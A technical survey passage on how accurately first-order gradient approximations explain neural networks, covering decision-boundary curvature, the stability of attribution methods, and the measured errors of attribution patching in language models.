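Studies of decision boundaries found a similar concentration. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that boundaries near natural images are almost flat in most directions and curve in a few, which are largely the same from one image to the next. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found that class scores changed greatly when images were moved along the curved directions and hardly at all along the flat ones. In one case, adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer made the network classify it as a frog.

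The score for a class was also often roughly symmetrical along a curved direction, so that adding or subtracting a pattern raised the score by about the same amount. A first-order approximation cannot represent this. The slope is zero at the point of symmetry, so the gradient predicts no change in a direction to which the network is highly sensitive.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature were inaccurate and derive a new one. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for a series of perpendicular directions in which the boundary was as close as possible. Boundaries curved notably more in the subspaces formed by these directions than in random subspaces. Adversarial training flattened the boundaries, and the training method affected curvature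 much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

Paiton and colleagues also found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly as they added up to 50 directions. Adversarial examples therefore fill a large region rather than lying at isolated points. Random noise still rarely reaches that region, because a random step in 3,072 dimensions has only about 13% of its length in any given 50-dimensional subspace.

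Boundary curvature is indirect evidence about the gradient's accuracy. It describes how the boundary bends in directions perpendicular to the gradient of the score difference at each point on the boundary, not how the score changes across the boundary. The loss measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are more direct evidence.

### How often similar inputs get similar explanations

The Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest pair of inputs anywhere, however unlikely that pair may be. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a weaker condition that only has to hold for most pairs. A function is probabilistically Lipschitz, with constant L, radius r and failure probability α, if

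P(|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − α

In the earlier example, a linear function with a gradient of length 5 in 3,072 dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of 5, but 95% of random steps satisfy the inequality with a constant of 0.18. However, the definition uses pairs of inputs from the data, and differences between real inputs may align with the gradient much more than random noise does.

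*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) connects this property to the stability of explanations. It defines an explanation method's astuteness as the probability that two inputs within distance r of each other receive attributions that differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs.

Their argument is easiest to follow for methods that remove one feature at a time, such as occlusion. The attributions φᵢ of feature i for two inputs differ by

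φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′) = [f(x) − f(x′)] − [f(x without i) − f(x′ without i)]

If the slope limit holds for both brackets, each is at most L‖x − x′‖, so the attributions for one feature differ by at most twice that. Combining all d features multiplies the limit by √d. Khan and colleagues prove three results of this kind:

- For methods that remove one feature at a time, astuteness is at least 1 − α with λ = 2√d L.
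- For SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over all subsets of the other features, λ is the same but the failure probability can be higher than α. This is because SHAP runs the model on inputs with many features missing, which may be unlike the data.
- For RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep the feature, λ = √d L, but the proof requires the slope limit to hold for every pair.

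For a CIFAR-10 image, 2√d is 111, so the guarantee is loose. In tests on seven datasets with four types of classifier, measured astuteness always exceeded the guaranteed level, often by a wide margin. Khan and colleagues set r to the median distance between training inputs, so about half of all pairs counted as close, and the test was less local than a reader would expect from the definition.

In another experiment, the same four-layer network was trained with a strong limit on its slope, a weak limit or none. Explanations of nearby inputs were more similar under stronger limits. Part of this gain may only reflect scale, because dividing a model's output by ten also divides its Lipschitz constant and all of these attributions by ten. This raises astuteness at any given λ but leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged.

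The theorems do not cover the plain gradient, whose stability depends on curvature instead. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows this for a model of the form f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a function of one variable. The gradient is H′(w·x)w, so between two inputs it changes by at most the largest value of |H″| times ‖w‖² times the distance between them. The steep line 100x has a large Lipschitz constant but a gradient that never changes, while the tiny sine wave has a smaller Lipschitz constant and a gradient that goes from 10 to −10 over a distance of 0.003.

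### Stable explanations can be wrong

An explanation that ignores the model can easily be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of assigning every feature an equal share of the credit, whatever the model and input. This explanation never changes and contains no information about the model.

Conversely, an accurate summary can be unstable. *φ-Table* (2025) considers a model that adds two features, x₁ + x₂, and a linear summary fitted to its outputs. If the features are almost always equal, 2x₁ or 2x₂ would fit nearly as well, so a small disturbance in the data can shift weight from one feature to the other. At a correlation of 0.99, the fitting procedure can magnify a disturbance a hundredfold, even though the original summary reproduces the model exactly. The paper also proves that a linear summary can have stable coefficients while capturing almost none of the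 model's behaviour.

Results from Khan and colleagues show the same separation in practice. They compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to outputs near the input, on four datasets and two types of classifier. As a measure of accuracy, they report how much the prediction changed after altering the features that each method had marked as important. The more astute method scored higher on this measure in only two of the eight comparisons, lower in five, and tied in one.

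An accurate explanation sometimes has to change abruptly because the model does. In the earlier loan example, the score's slope jumps, so an explanation that varied smoothly across the jump would give the wrong rate on at least one side. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can certify the stability of any attribution method, but a certificate of stability alone does not show that an explanation is accurate.

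The plain gradient is a partial exception, because its prediction is exact if the gradient is constant along the whole step. Comparing the gradient at only the two ends of the step can't show that it is constant. The sine wave's gradient is 10 at both zero and 0.999, so it predicts that the output rises by 9.99 between them, but the output at 0.999 is back at zero.

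## What attribution methods assume about distance

A gradient taken at one input can give a very inaccurate estimate of how the output changes over a long step, as in the sine wave example. Several attribution methods therefore average the model's behaviour over many inputs. In effect, each method fits a linear function to the model, and the inputs used for the fit determine the distance over which that function is accurate.

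### Five methods on one function

Consider a function of two features that depends only on the total z = x₁ + 2x₂. The output equals z until z reaches 3, then grows at a tenth of that rate:

f = z if z ≤ 3, and f = 3 + 0.1(z − 3) if z > 3

At the reference input (3, 1), z is 5 and the function is saturated, with an output of 3.2. Setting x₂ to zero lowers the output to 3, setting x₁ to zero lowers it to 2, and setting both to zero lowers it to 0.

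The plain gradient, (0.1, 0.2), is the output's exact rate of change with respect to each feature at the reference input. Gradient × input extrapolates these slopes to an all-zero input, which gives attributions of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for x₁ and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for x₂.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. This average equals the gradient of the average output, so SmoothGrad returns the exact gradient of a blurred model, whose output at any input is the original model's average output over noisy copies of that input. If the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1, z falls below 3 about 19% of the time. The average slope in z is then 0.27, and SmoothGrad returns (0.27, 0.53).

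LIME switches features off at random, runs the model on the resulting samples and fits a linear regression to the outputs, giving more weight to samples that resemble the original. Its attributions are the regression coefficients. With two features there are only four possible samples. The default weights in the image version of LIME are 1 for the original, 0.50 for each sample with one feature missing and 0.0003 for the sample with both missing. The last sample has almost no influence on the fit, so the coefficients are the effects of removing one feature at a time, 1.2 and 0.2.

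Integrated gradients averages each feature's gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's difference from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, z runs from 0 to 5. The output's slope with respect to z is 1 for three-fifths of the path and 0.1 for the rest, an average of 0.64. The attributions are 1.92 and 1.28, which add up to 3.2, the whole difference in output.

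| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| LIME | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.92 | 1.28 |

The first two methods rank x₂ higher and the other three rank x₁ higher. The rankings differ because some methods measure a rate and others measure a contribution, as in the example of the two investments, which has nothing to do with distance. To see the effect of distance, we can convert each attribution to a slope and use it to predict the same four steps.

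| Step | True change | Gradient, gradient × input | SmoothGrad | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower x₁ by 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Set x₂ to zero | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.53 | −0.2 | −1.28 |
| Set x₁ to zero | −1.2 | −0.3 | −0.80 | −1.2 | −1.92 |
| Set both to zero | −3.2 | −0.5 | −1.33 | −1.4 | −3.2 |

The gradient is exact as long as z stays above 3, LIME is exact for single removals, and integrated gradients is exact for removing everything. SmoothGrad is not exact for any of these because it is fitted over random noise in all directions.

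### What averaging costs

Integrated gradients correctly predicts the change in output over the longest step but overstates the change over the shortest one sixfold. Some error is unavoidable here. Removing the two features separately lowers the output by 1.2 and 0.2, so a linear function that matched both results would predict a drop of 1.4 when they are removed together, but the actual drop is 3.2. Integrated gradients is also inaccurate along its own path. Halfway to the baseline, its average slopes predict a drop of 1.6, but the output has fallen by only 0.7.

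The analyst also has to choose a noise width, a weighting or a baseline, and the attributions depend heavily on that choice.

| Method | Setting | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Noise of 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| SmoothGrad | Noise of 2 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| LIME | Default weights | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| LIME | Equal weights | 2.10 | 1.10 |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline (0, 0) | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline (2, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

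With a noise width of 2, SmoothGrad's slopes predict the effect of removing x₁ almost exactly (1.18 against the actual 1.2) but overstate the effect of removing x₂ fourfold. No single width gives accurate predictions for both. Blurring also changes the output being explained. With a width of 1, the blurred model returns 3.0 at the reference input, where the real model returns 3.2.

The second baseline might be the average input in a dataset. The path from it stays in the flat part of the function, so the two features receive equal attributions that sum to only 0.2. That sum is correct for this baseline, but a reader who sees only the attributions cannot tell which baseline was used.

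A gradient-based explanation can also depend on a distance if the gradient is estimated numerically. *T-Explainer* (Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to explain models whose internals the analyst can't see. It estimates each partial derivative by moving a feature up and down by h and dividing the difference in output by 2h. In the example above, moving x₁ up and down by 3 gives a slope of 0.25 instead of 0.1. *T-Explainer* automatically searches for an h that balances rounding error against approximation error. The paper also applies the method to models that aren't differentiable, such as decision trees. A tree's output is constant between thresholds, so a nonzero estimate means that h was large enough to cross one, and the explanation describes the tree's behavior within a distance h of the input.

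### Explanations as fitted linear functions

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put these methods into one framework. Let x₀ be the reference input, ξ a random perturbation of it drawn from a distribution Z, and G a class of simple models, such as all linear functions. A loss ℓ measures how far a simple model g is from f at the perturbed input. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest average loss:

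g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

They show that eight popular methods all solve this problem with linear functions and differ only in their perturbations and their loss.

| Method | Perturbed inputs | What the linear function matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise, in the limit of zero width | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
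| Gradient × input | The input scaled by a factor approaching 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Features switched off at random, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off at random, with weights from game theory | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Outputs |

Matching gradients leads to averaging because the vector with the smallest mean squared distance to a set of gradients is their mean. Matching outputs gives the same result when the noise is Gaussian. Earlier work proved that C-LIME, which matches outputs, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, then converge to the same explanation.

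The framework leads to what Han and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any model in G can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation from G fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst loss is at least d(f, G). This follows because every model in G has, by definition, a loss of at least d(f, G) at some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

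In the two-feature example, no linear function comes within 0.45 of the true output at all four combinations of present and absent features. If f is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint.

The theorem doesn't specify where the bad neighbourhood is, which could be just beyond the inputs used for the fit or so far away that no real input falls there. So although the theorem rules out a single explanation that is best for every purpose, it doesn't give the radius within which a particular explanation is reliable.

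Han and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 economic and health indicators. For 100 test cases, they took the features that each method had marked as least important and either set them to zero or added Gaussian noise to them. The better the method, the less this should change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best with noise.

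The experiment mostly separates methods that measure a feature's contribution from methods that measure the output's rate of change, so distance is probably not the main reason for this split. Gradient × input uses the same slopes as the plain gradient, yet it fell in the same group as the methods that fit over long distances. Every attribution in that group includes the size of the feature as well as the slope. An indicator already close to zero can't change much when an analyst sets it to zero, but noise can still move it a long way.

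The same distinction affects Han and colleagues' advice on choosing a method. They propose that an explanation of a linear model should recover the model's weights. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do so, and they recommend these methods for continuous data. The other methods return each weight times the feature's value, which fails this test but is correct when the question is how much each feature contributed. They note that integrated gradients and gradient × input also pass after a small change to the loss that drops the multiplication by the input.

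A stronger objection applies to methods that only switch features on and off. Suppose a model adds up terms of the form sin(wᵢxᵢ), and each wᵢxᵢ is a nonzero multiple of π. The output is then zero whichever features are present, so every attribution is zero, even though the output rises and falls as any feature goes from its current value to zero.

### When the methods agree with gradient × input

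Taimeskhanov and Garreau state their earlier result, for attribution methods that meet three common requirements, as a lemma. For a smooth model f, a baseline x′ and any point x₀,

φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R)

where φ(x, f) is the list of attributions, ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, and R is the remainder of the first-order approximation at x₀.

The proof splits f into its first-order approximation and its remainder. Because the attributions for a sum of models add up, a method can treat the two parts separately. The first-order approximation is linear, so the other two requirements allow only one attribution for it, which gives each feature its slope times its difference from the baseline. Methods that meet the requirements can therefore differ only in how they divide the remainder among the features.

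Integrated gradients meets all three requirements, so we can apply the lemma to the two-feature function. (The lemma needs a smooth function, but rounding off the kink very slightly would hardly change the numbers.)

| Point x₀ | First term | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input (3, 1) | (0.3, 0.2) | (1.62, 1.08) | (1.92, 1.28) |
| The baseline (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (−1.08, −0.72) | (1.92, 1.28) |

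When the gradient is taken at the input, the correction is more than five times as large as the term it corrects. The lemma is true for any x₀, however inaccurate the gradient there, so it doesn't show that the methods agree unless the correction is small.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude from their result that these requirements are too restrictive, because they lead different methods to give similar attributions. That conclusion holds for nearly linear models, but in a strongly curved model, two methods that satisfy every requirement can still disagree. For example, LIME with equal weights satisfies all three requirements when there are two features, yet it returns (2.1, 1.1) where integrated gradients returns (1.92, 1.28).

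### Between an image and its masked version

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, examine how the gradient relates to the effects of masking. The image version of LIME divides a picture into patches of similar colour, called superpixels. It then makes 1,000 copies of the picture, and in each copy it replaces each superpixel by its average colour with probability one half. Finally, it fits its regression to the model's outputs on these copies.

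These copies are far from the original. The photographs in the experiments averaged about 60 superpixels. With 60 superpixels, about 95% of copies have between 23 and 37 masked, and only about one in 600,000 has at least four-fifths of the picture intact. Giving nearby copies more weight cannot correct this, because LIME almost never generates one. So although LIME's default setting describes single removals in the two-feature example, in practice it describes pictures with about half their superpixels masked.

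Garreau and Mardaoui analyze a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. They prove that if the shape spans p superpixels, LIME gives each one a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1) when the weights are nearly equal. For five superpixels this is about 0.06, although masking any one of them lowers the output from 1 to 0. The coefficients are small because most half-masked copies already hide part of the shape, so masking another part doesn't change the output. The gradient understates the effect even more, because it is zero almost everywhere.

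For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is exactly the sum, over its pixels, of each weight times the pixel's difference from the replacement colour. Garreau and Mardaoui asked whether the same formula could give LIME's explanation of a network, with the gradient at the image in place of the weights. They give two reasons why one gradient is not enough. First, the network is not linear between the image and its masked version, which they show by plotting the output of the InceptionV3 classifier along the straight line between the two. Second, when the network is confident, saturation can make the gradient at either end close to zero.

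They therefore averaged the gradient at 20 points along the line, which amounts to summing integrated gradients over each superpixel. For 1,000 images per model, they listed the five superpixels with the largest positive values under each method and compared the lists. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in at least one, which would be about 0.05 for random lists.

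| Model | Images | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | Photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | Photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | Photographs | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means the lists share between two and three of their five superpixels. The values were quite different even where the lists agreed. So in large networks, averaging along one line recovers part of LIME's ranking but does not closely match its values. This is plausible because the line fades all the superpixels together, while LIME masks different halves of the picture. The experiment did not include the gradient at the image alone, so it doesn't measure how much averaging helped.

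### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Some methods take the gradient at a different point. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a network's output score backwards through its layers, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the input. Its proponents have justified it with a theory called Deep Taylor Decomposition, which takes the gradient at a root point, an input close to x where the output is zero. Each feature's attribution is the output's slope with respect to that feature at the root point, times the feature's change from the root point to x. The root point is therefore the reference input, and the step runs from it to x. Because the output at the root point is zero, the attributions add up to the whole score if there is no remainder.

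In a ReLU network, this is guaranteed only if the root point lies in the same linear region as x. These regions can be tiny, as the MNIST measurements showed, and may contain no input that gives an output of zero. Deep Taylor Decomposition is meant to avoid this problem by using a separate root point for each layer, where the function to approximate is simpler. But Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove that this doesn't enlarge the permitted region. At every layer, the root point must still lie in the linear region of the part of the network that follows.

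The standard rules for choosing root points don't check this condition. Sixt and Landgraf tested four rules on a network with three layers of ten units and random weights. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root points. Under every rule, some root points had a different gradient and so lay in a different region. Under one rule, only 38.7% had the same gradient, and the share in the input's region may be lower still because separate regions can have the same gradient. Under that rule, 13.85% of the root points also gave exactly the same network output as the input, so there was no change in output to explain.

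The result refutes a general guarantee, but because the network was small and untrained, it doesn't show how often the rules fail in practice. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because they can have many more regions. Finding a different gradient also isn't enough to determine the size of the error, as the 250% change along adversarial steps showed.

Their proofs also show that the method is hard to repair. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root point, which it was meant to improve on. If the root points change with the input, the attributions depend on how they change, and a suitable choice can justify any explanation.

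### The error in computing integrated gradients

Integrated gradients assumes that the analyst can average the gradient over the whole path from the baseline to the input. In practice, software computes the gradient at a limited number of evenly spaced points. The usual advice is to add points until the attributions sum to roughly the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, which takes between 20 and 1,000 points.

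Sotoudeh and Thakur checked this advice on the path from a black image to each CIFAR-10 test image. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant between boundaries, so they could use ExactLine to compute the true average along each path.

| Network | Error with the usual number of points | Gradients needed for the exact answer | Points needed for a 5% error, usual rule | Points needed for a 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
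|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 45% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

The usual check misses these errors because it tests only the total, which can be right even when one pixel's attribution is too high and another's is too low. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two ends of the path half the weight of the other points, reduced the number of points needed for a typical image by 20% to 40%, although it was less accurate for some images. The last two columns leave out images that needed more than 1,000 points.

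These errors may also affect the comparison with LIME. Garreau and Mardaoui used 20 points, far fewer than even the small CIFAR-10 network needed for a 5% error. Summing over the pixels in a superpixel should cancel some of the error, but part of the disagreement in the largest networks could come from inaccurate averages.

### Words have no small steps

The shortest possible step in text is to the nearest other word, which can be far away. As a rough illustration, suppose a vocabulary of 50,000 words had vectors of equal length pointing in random directions in 1,000 dimensions. A typical word's nearest neighbour would be more than 90% as far away as an average word, and the step to it would be longer than the word's own vector. Real vocabularies place related words closer together, but each word still has a gap around it that contains no other words.

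Han and colleagues conclude that none of the eight methods suits this kind of input. Methods based on gradients or continuous noise describe the points between words, and methods that switch features off can describe removing a word but not replacing it with another.

Researchers use first-order estimates for text anyway, because they save so much computation. The estimates differ in where the step ends:

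- *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes the standard estimate for removing a word, which is gradient × input summed over the entries of the word's vector. The step ends at a vector of zeros, which is not a word.
- *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each word or word fragment contributes to the score that a reward model gives a piece of text. The step runs between the fragment's vector and that of an empty placeholder. One backward pass replaces a separate run for every fragment.
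- *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) looks for single words that would change a text classifier's decision. It replaces one word with a mask symbol, takes the gradient there and multiplies it by the difference between each candidate's vector and the mask's. For a sentence of 20 words and a vocabulary of 30,000, 20 gradients give estimates for 600,000 replacements.

In the last case, the analyst uses one gradient to estimate the effect of stepping to every word in the vocabulary. These steps go in thousands of directions and vary in length, so the relative error can also vary widely from one word to the next. This matters less if the analyst uses the estimates only to shortlist words and then runs the classifier on them.

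Two wordings can be close in meaning but too far apart for a first-order approximation to be accurate. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a first-order expansion to study why language models respond differently to prompts that mean the same thing. It treats the remainder as negligible because the two prompts lie close together in the model's internal space. On this assumption, they should give the next word nearly the same probability if the gradient times the distance is small. But a small gradient can also be a sign of saturation, and the prompts are close enough only if the distance between them is within the reliable radius in that direction.

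An analyst can avoid the approximation by making the replacement and running the model on the altered input. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) swaps a word for its nearest neighbours, samples several answers to the original and altered prompts, and tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. This measures the effect of the shortest steps that text allows, but it requires many model runs for each word.

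Researchers seem not to have directly measured how far first-order estimates of the effect of replacing a word are from the true effect. The closest measurement is of changes to a model's internal activations. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tests the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on eight worked solutions to school mathematics problems. It shrinks one token's activation at one layer by a chosen fraction and records how much the log-probability of the answer falls. The median fall was within about 10% of the first-order prediction.

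This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about replacing words. A median can be accurate even when individual predictions are far too high or too low, as long as the errors balance. The test also covered only the quarter of cases with the largest effects, in one small model. Unlike shrinking an activation, replacing a word also changes the activation's direction, and it does so at the start of the network, so every later layer adds to the remainder. Replacing one real activation with another is a closer parallel. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) does this with whole internal states and reports median errors of only 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model.

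## Replacing activations in language models: the error measured

A gradient can predict the effect of replacing one internal activation with another, and researchers can check the prediction by making the replacement and running the rest of the model. They have done this for many thousands of language model components. The error is small for most of them but can be large for the few that matter most to an explanation.

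### One prompt, two methods

*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) explains both methods with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers, continues it with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt, for which the right answer is "John". The output to explain is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The next word should be a name in both prompts, and taking the difference cancels the effect of whatever the model computes to determine this.

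In activation patching, Nanda runs the corrupted prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the clean prompt. If the output moves from "John" towards "Mary", that activation carries information about which name is repeated. Nanda patched the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to at each position in the text. In the early layers, patching changed the answer only when applied at the repeated name, the one word that differs between the two prompts. After layers 7 and 8, it changed the answer only when applied at the last word, so the model moves the information from the repeated name to the last word in those layers.

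Attribution patching estimates the same effects from the gradient at the corrupted activation, which is therefore the reference input.

The estimate is popular because it saves so much computation. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs (a token is a word or word fragment). Attribution patching needs two runs and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as four runs, so Nanda puts the speed-up at 30,000 times. Patching single neurons would take far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B.

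Both papers recommend ranking all the components by the estimate, then patching the ones at the top. Overestimates do little harm because patching exposes them. Underestimates are worse, since nobody patches a component near the bottom of the list.

### Known failures and their fixes

Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 Small. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and most whole layers, but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP layer (a layer of neurons that processes each position separately). The first MLP layer seems to act as an extension of the model's word vectors, and there are no small steps between words.

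The first-order approximation's error in the residual stream comes largely from layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a fixed length before each layer uses it. Suppose the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one, and the two final residual vectors have the same length but point 60° apart. Replacing the corrupted vector with the clean one raises the logit difference by 6, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 4.5, or 3 if the vectors are 90° apart. The prediction is too small because stretching or shrinking the original vector has no effect after normalisation, so the gradient gives no weight to the part of the step that lies along it.

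Nanda's remedy is to treat the scaling factor as a constant when computing the gradient. In this example, the prediction is then exactly 6 because the two vectors have the same length. The remedy is less suitable when the model uses the rescaling as part of its computation.

Some components have a large estimated effect based on the gradient but little effect when replaced. GPT-2 Small has backup heads, which take over when a head that normally supplies the name stops working. Nanda suggests that their adjustments roughly cancel over the whole step but not partway along it, so the slope at the start can be steep even though the output ends up almost where it began.

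Kramár and colleagues studied the more damaging case, in which the estimate is far too small. One cause is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at that position and earlier ones, and a softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to one. If only one key changes, its weight is a logistic function of its match with the query. As in the earlier logistic example, when the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.015.

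Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than running the model twice. In Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, many of the worst underestimates had been for queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot, and the fix removed most of them.

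The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To find such components, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call GradDrop. They block the gradient through one layer at a time, which gives one estimate per layer, and average the absolute values of these estimates. In the example, suppose the model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, and with their scaling the average is about 0.05. This is only half the true effect, but it moves the component much higher in the ranking.

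The evidence for cancellation in real models is weaker than for saturation. The three neurons that gained most from GradDrop had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two ratios point to strong cancellation, but the third neuron had no direct effect to cancel. GradDrop also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

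AtP* is attribution patching with both fixes. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than any method not based on gradients, and AtP* usually improved on it. AtP* did notably worse on a name-completion task when the researchers reversed the direction of patching, which makes the other prompt's activation the reference input. They had no satisfactory explanation for this.

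These tests measured whether the estimates ranked components correctly. Kramár and colleagues say they present no evidence about how closely the estimates match the true effects in size.

### How far the sizes are off

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the sizes of estimated and true effects for connections between pairs of components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.53. Syed et al. took the slope to mean that attribution patching makes effects look twice as important as they are.

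Scatter alone, without a general tendency to overestimate, is enough to produce the slope of about one half. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two variables' spreads. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the estimates and the true effects were about equally spread out. For one outlying connection, though, the estimate was too large. As its activation moved gradually from one value to the other, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial rate of change overstated the effect of the whole step.

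The error depends heavily on what the analyst replaces. Zhang and Wang measured it for several kinds of component in Pythia-410M. The table shows median errors relative to the size of the effect, before and after a correction for curvature described below.

| What the researchers replaced | Median error of the estimate | After one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4.1% | 1.1% |
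| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

This supports Nanda's view that the estimate works for small pieces of the model and fails for large ones. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into thousands of more specific directions, called features, which are even smaller pieces. For about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2, the correlation between estimated and true effects was above 0.999.

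### Whose curvature matters

Zhang and Wang attribute the error to curvature in the rest of the network rather than in the component itself. They patched neurons before the activation function f and reasoned that if the neuron's own curvature caused the error, the error should be about ½f″(z)δ², where z is the neuron's input and δ is the change in that input. But the curvature of the final score differed from f″(z) by factors of 2 to 66, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using f″(z) to correct the estimates gave errors above 750%, much worse than with no correction.

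This shows that an analyst cannot predict the error from the neuron's own curvature alone. It does not show that the neuron's bend is harmless. If h is the function computed by the rest of the network, the score is h(f(z)), and its second derivative is

h″·f′(z)² + h′·f″(z)

In the error, a neuron's curvature is multiplied by h′, the slope of the rest of the network. Because h′ varies greatly from neuron to neuron and can be positive or negative, a comparison of curvature with error that leaves out h′ would show little correlation even if curvature caused all of the error.

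The table above suggests that a neuron's activation function, f, causes most of the error. Patching the neuron after f removes f from the step, and the median error drops from 35% to 4%, or from 35% to 6% in Pythia-2.8B. The simplest remedy for a neuron is therefore to take the gradient after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues did. This isn't possible for the output of an attention head, where all the curvature comes from later layers.

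### The reliability score and the correction

In a smooth model, the remainder is ½δᵀHδ plus a cubic term, where H is here the Hessian of the output with respect to the activation. Zhang and Wang divide the first part by the estimate to get a reliability score:

score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

This is the earlier formula for the relative error of a short step, applied to an activation. A score near 1 means that the leading omitted term could cancel the estimate entirely or double it. The true relative error differs from the score by at most a fraction α of the score, where

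α = L₃‖δ‖³ / (3|δᵀHδ|)

and L₃ limits how fast the Hessian changes along the step. An analyst rarely knows L₃. Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points on each path, and the resulting limit on the cubic term held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. With the true L₃ it would always hold, so in the other cases the Hessian changed faster somewhere than the three points revealed.

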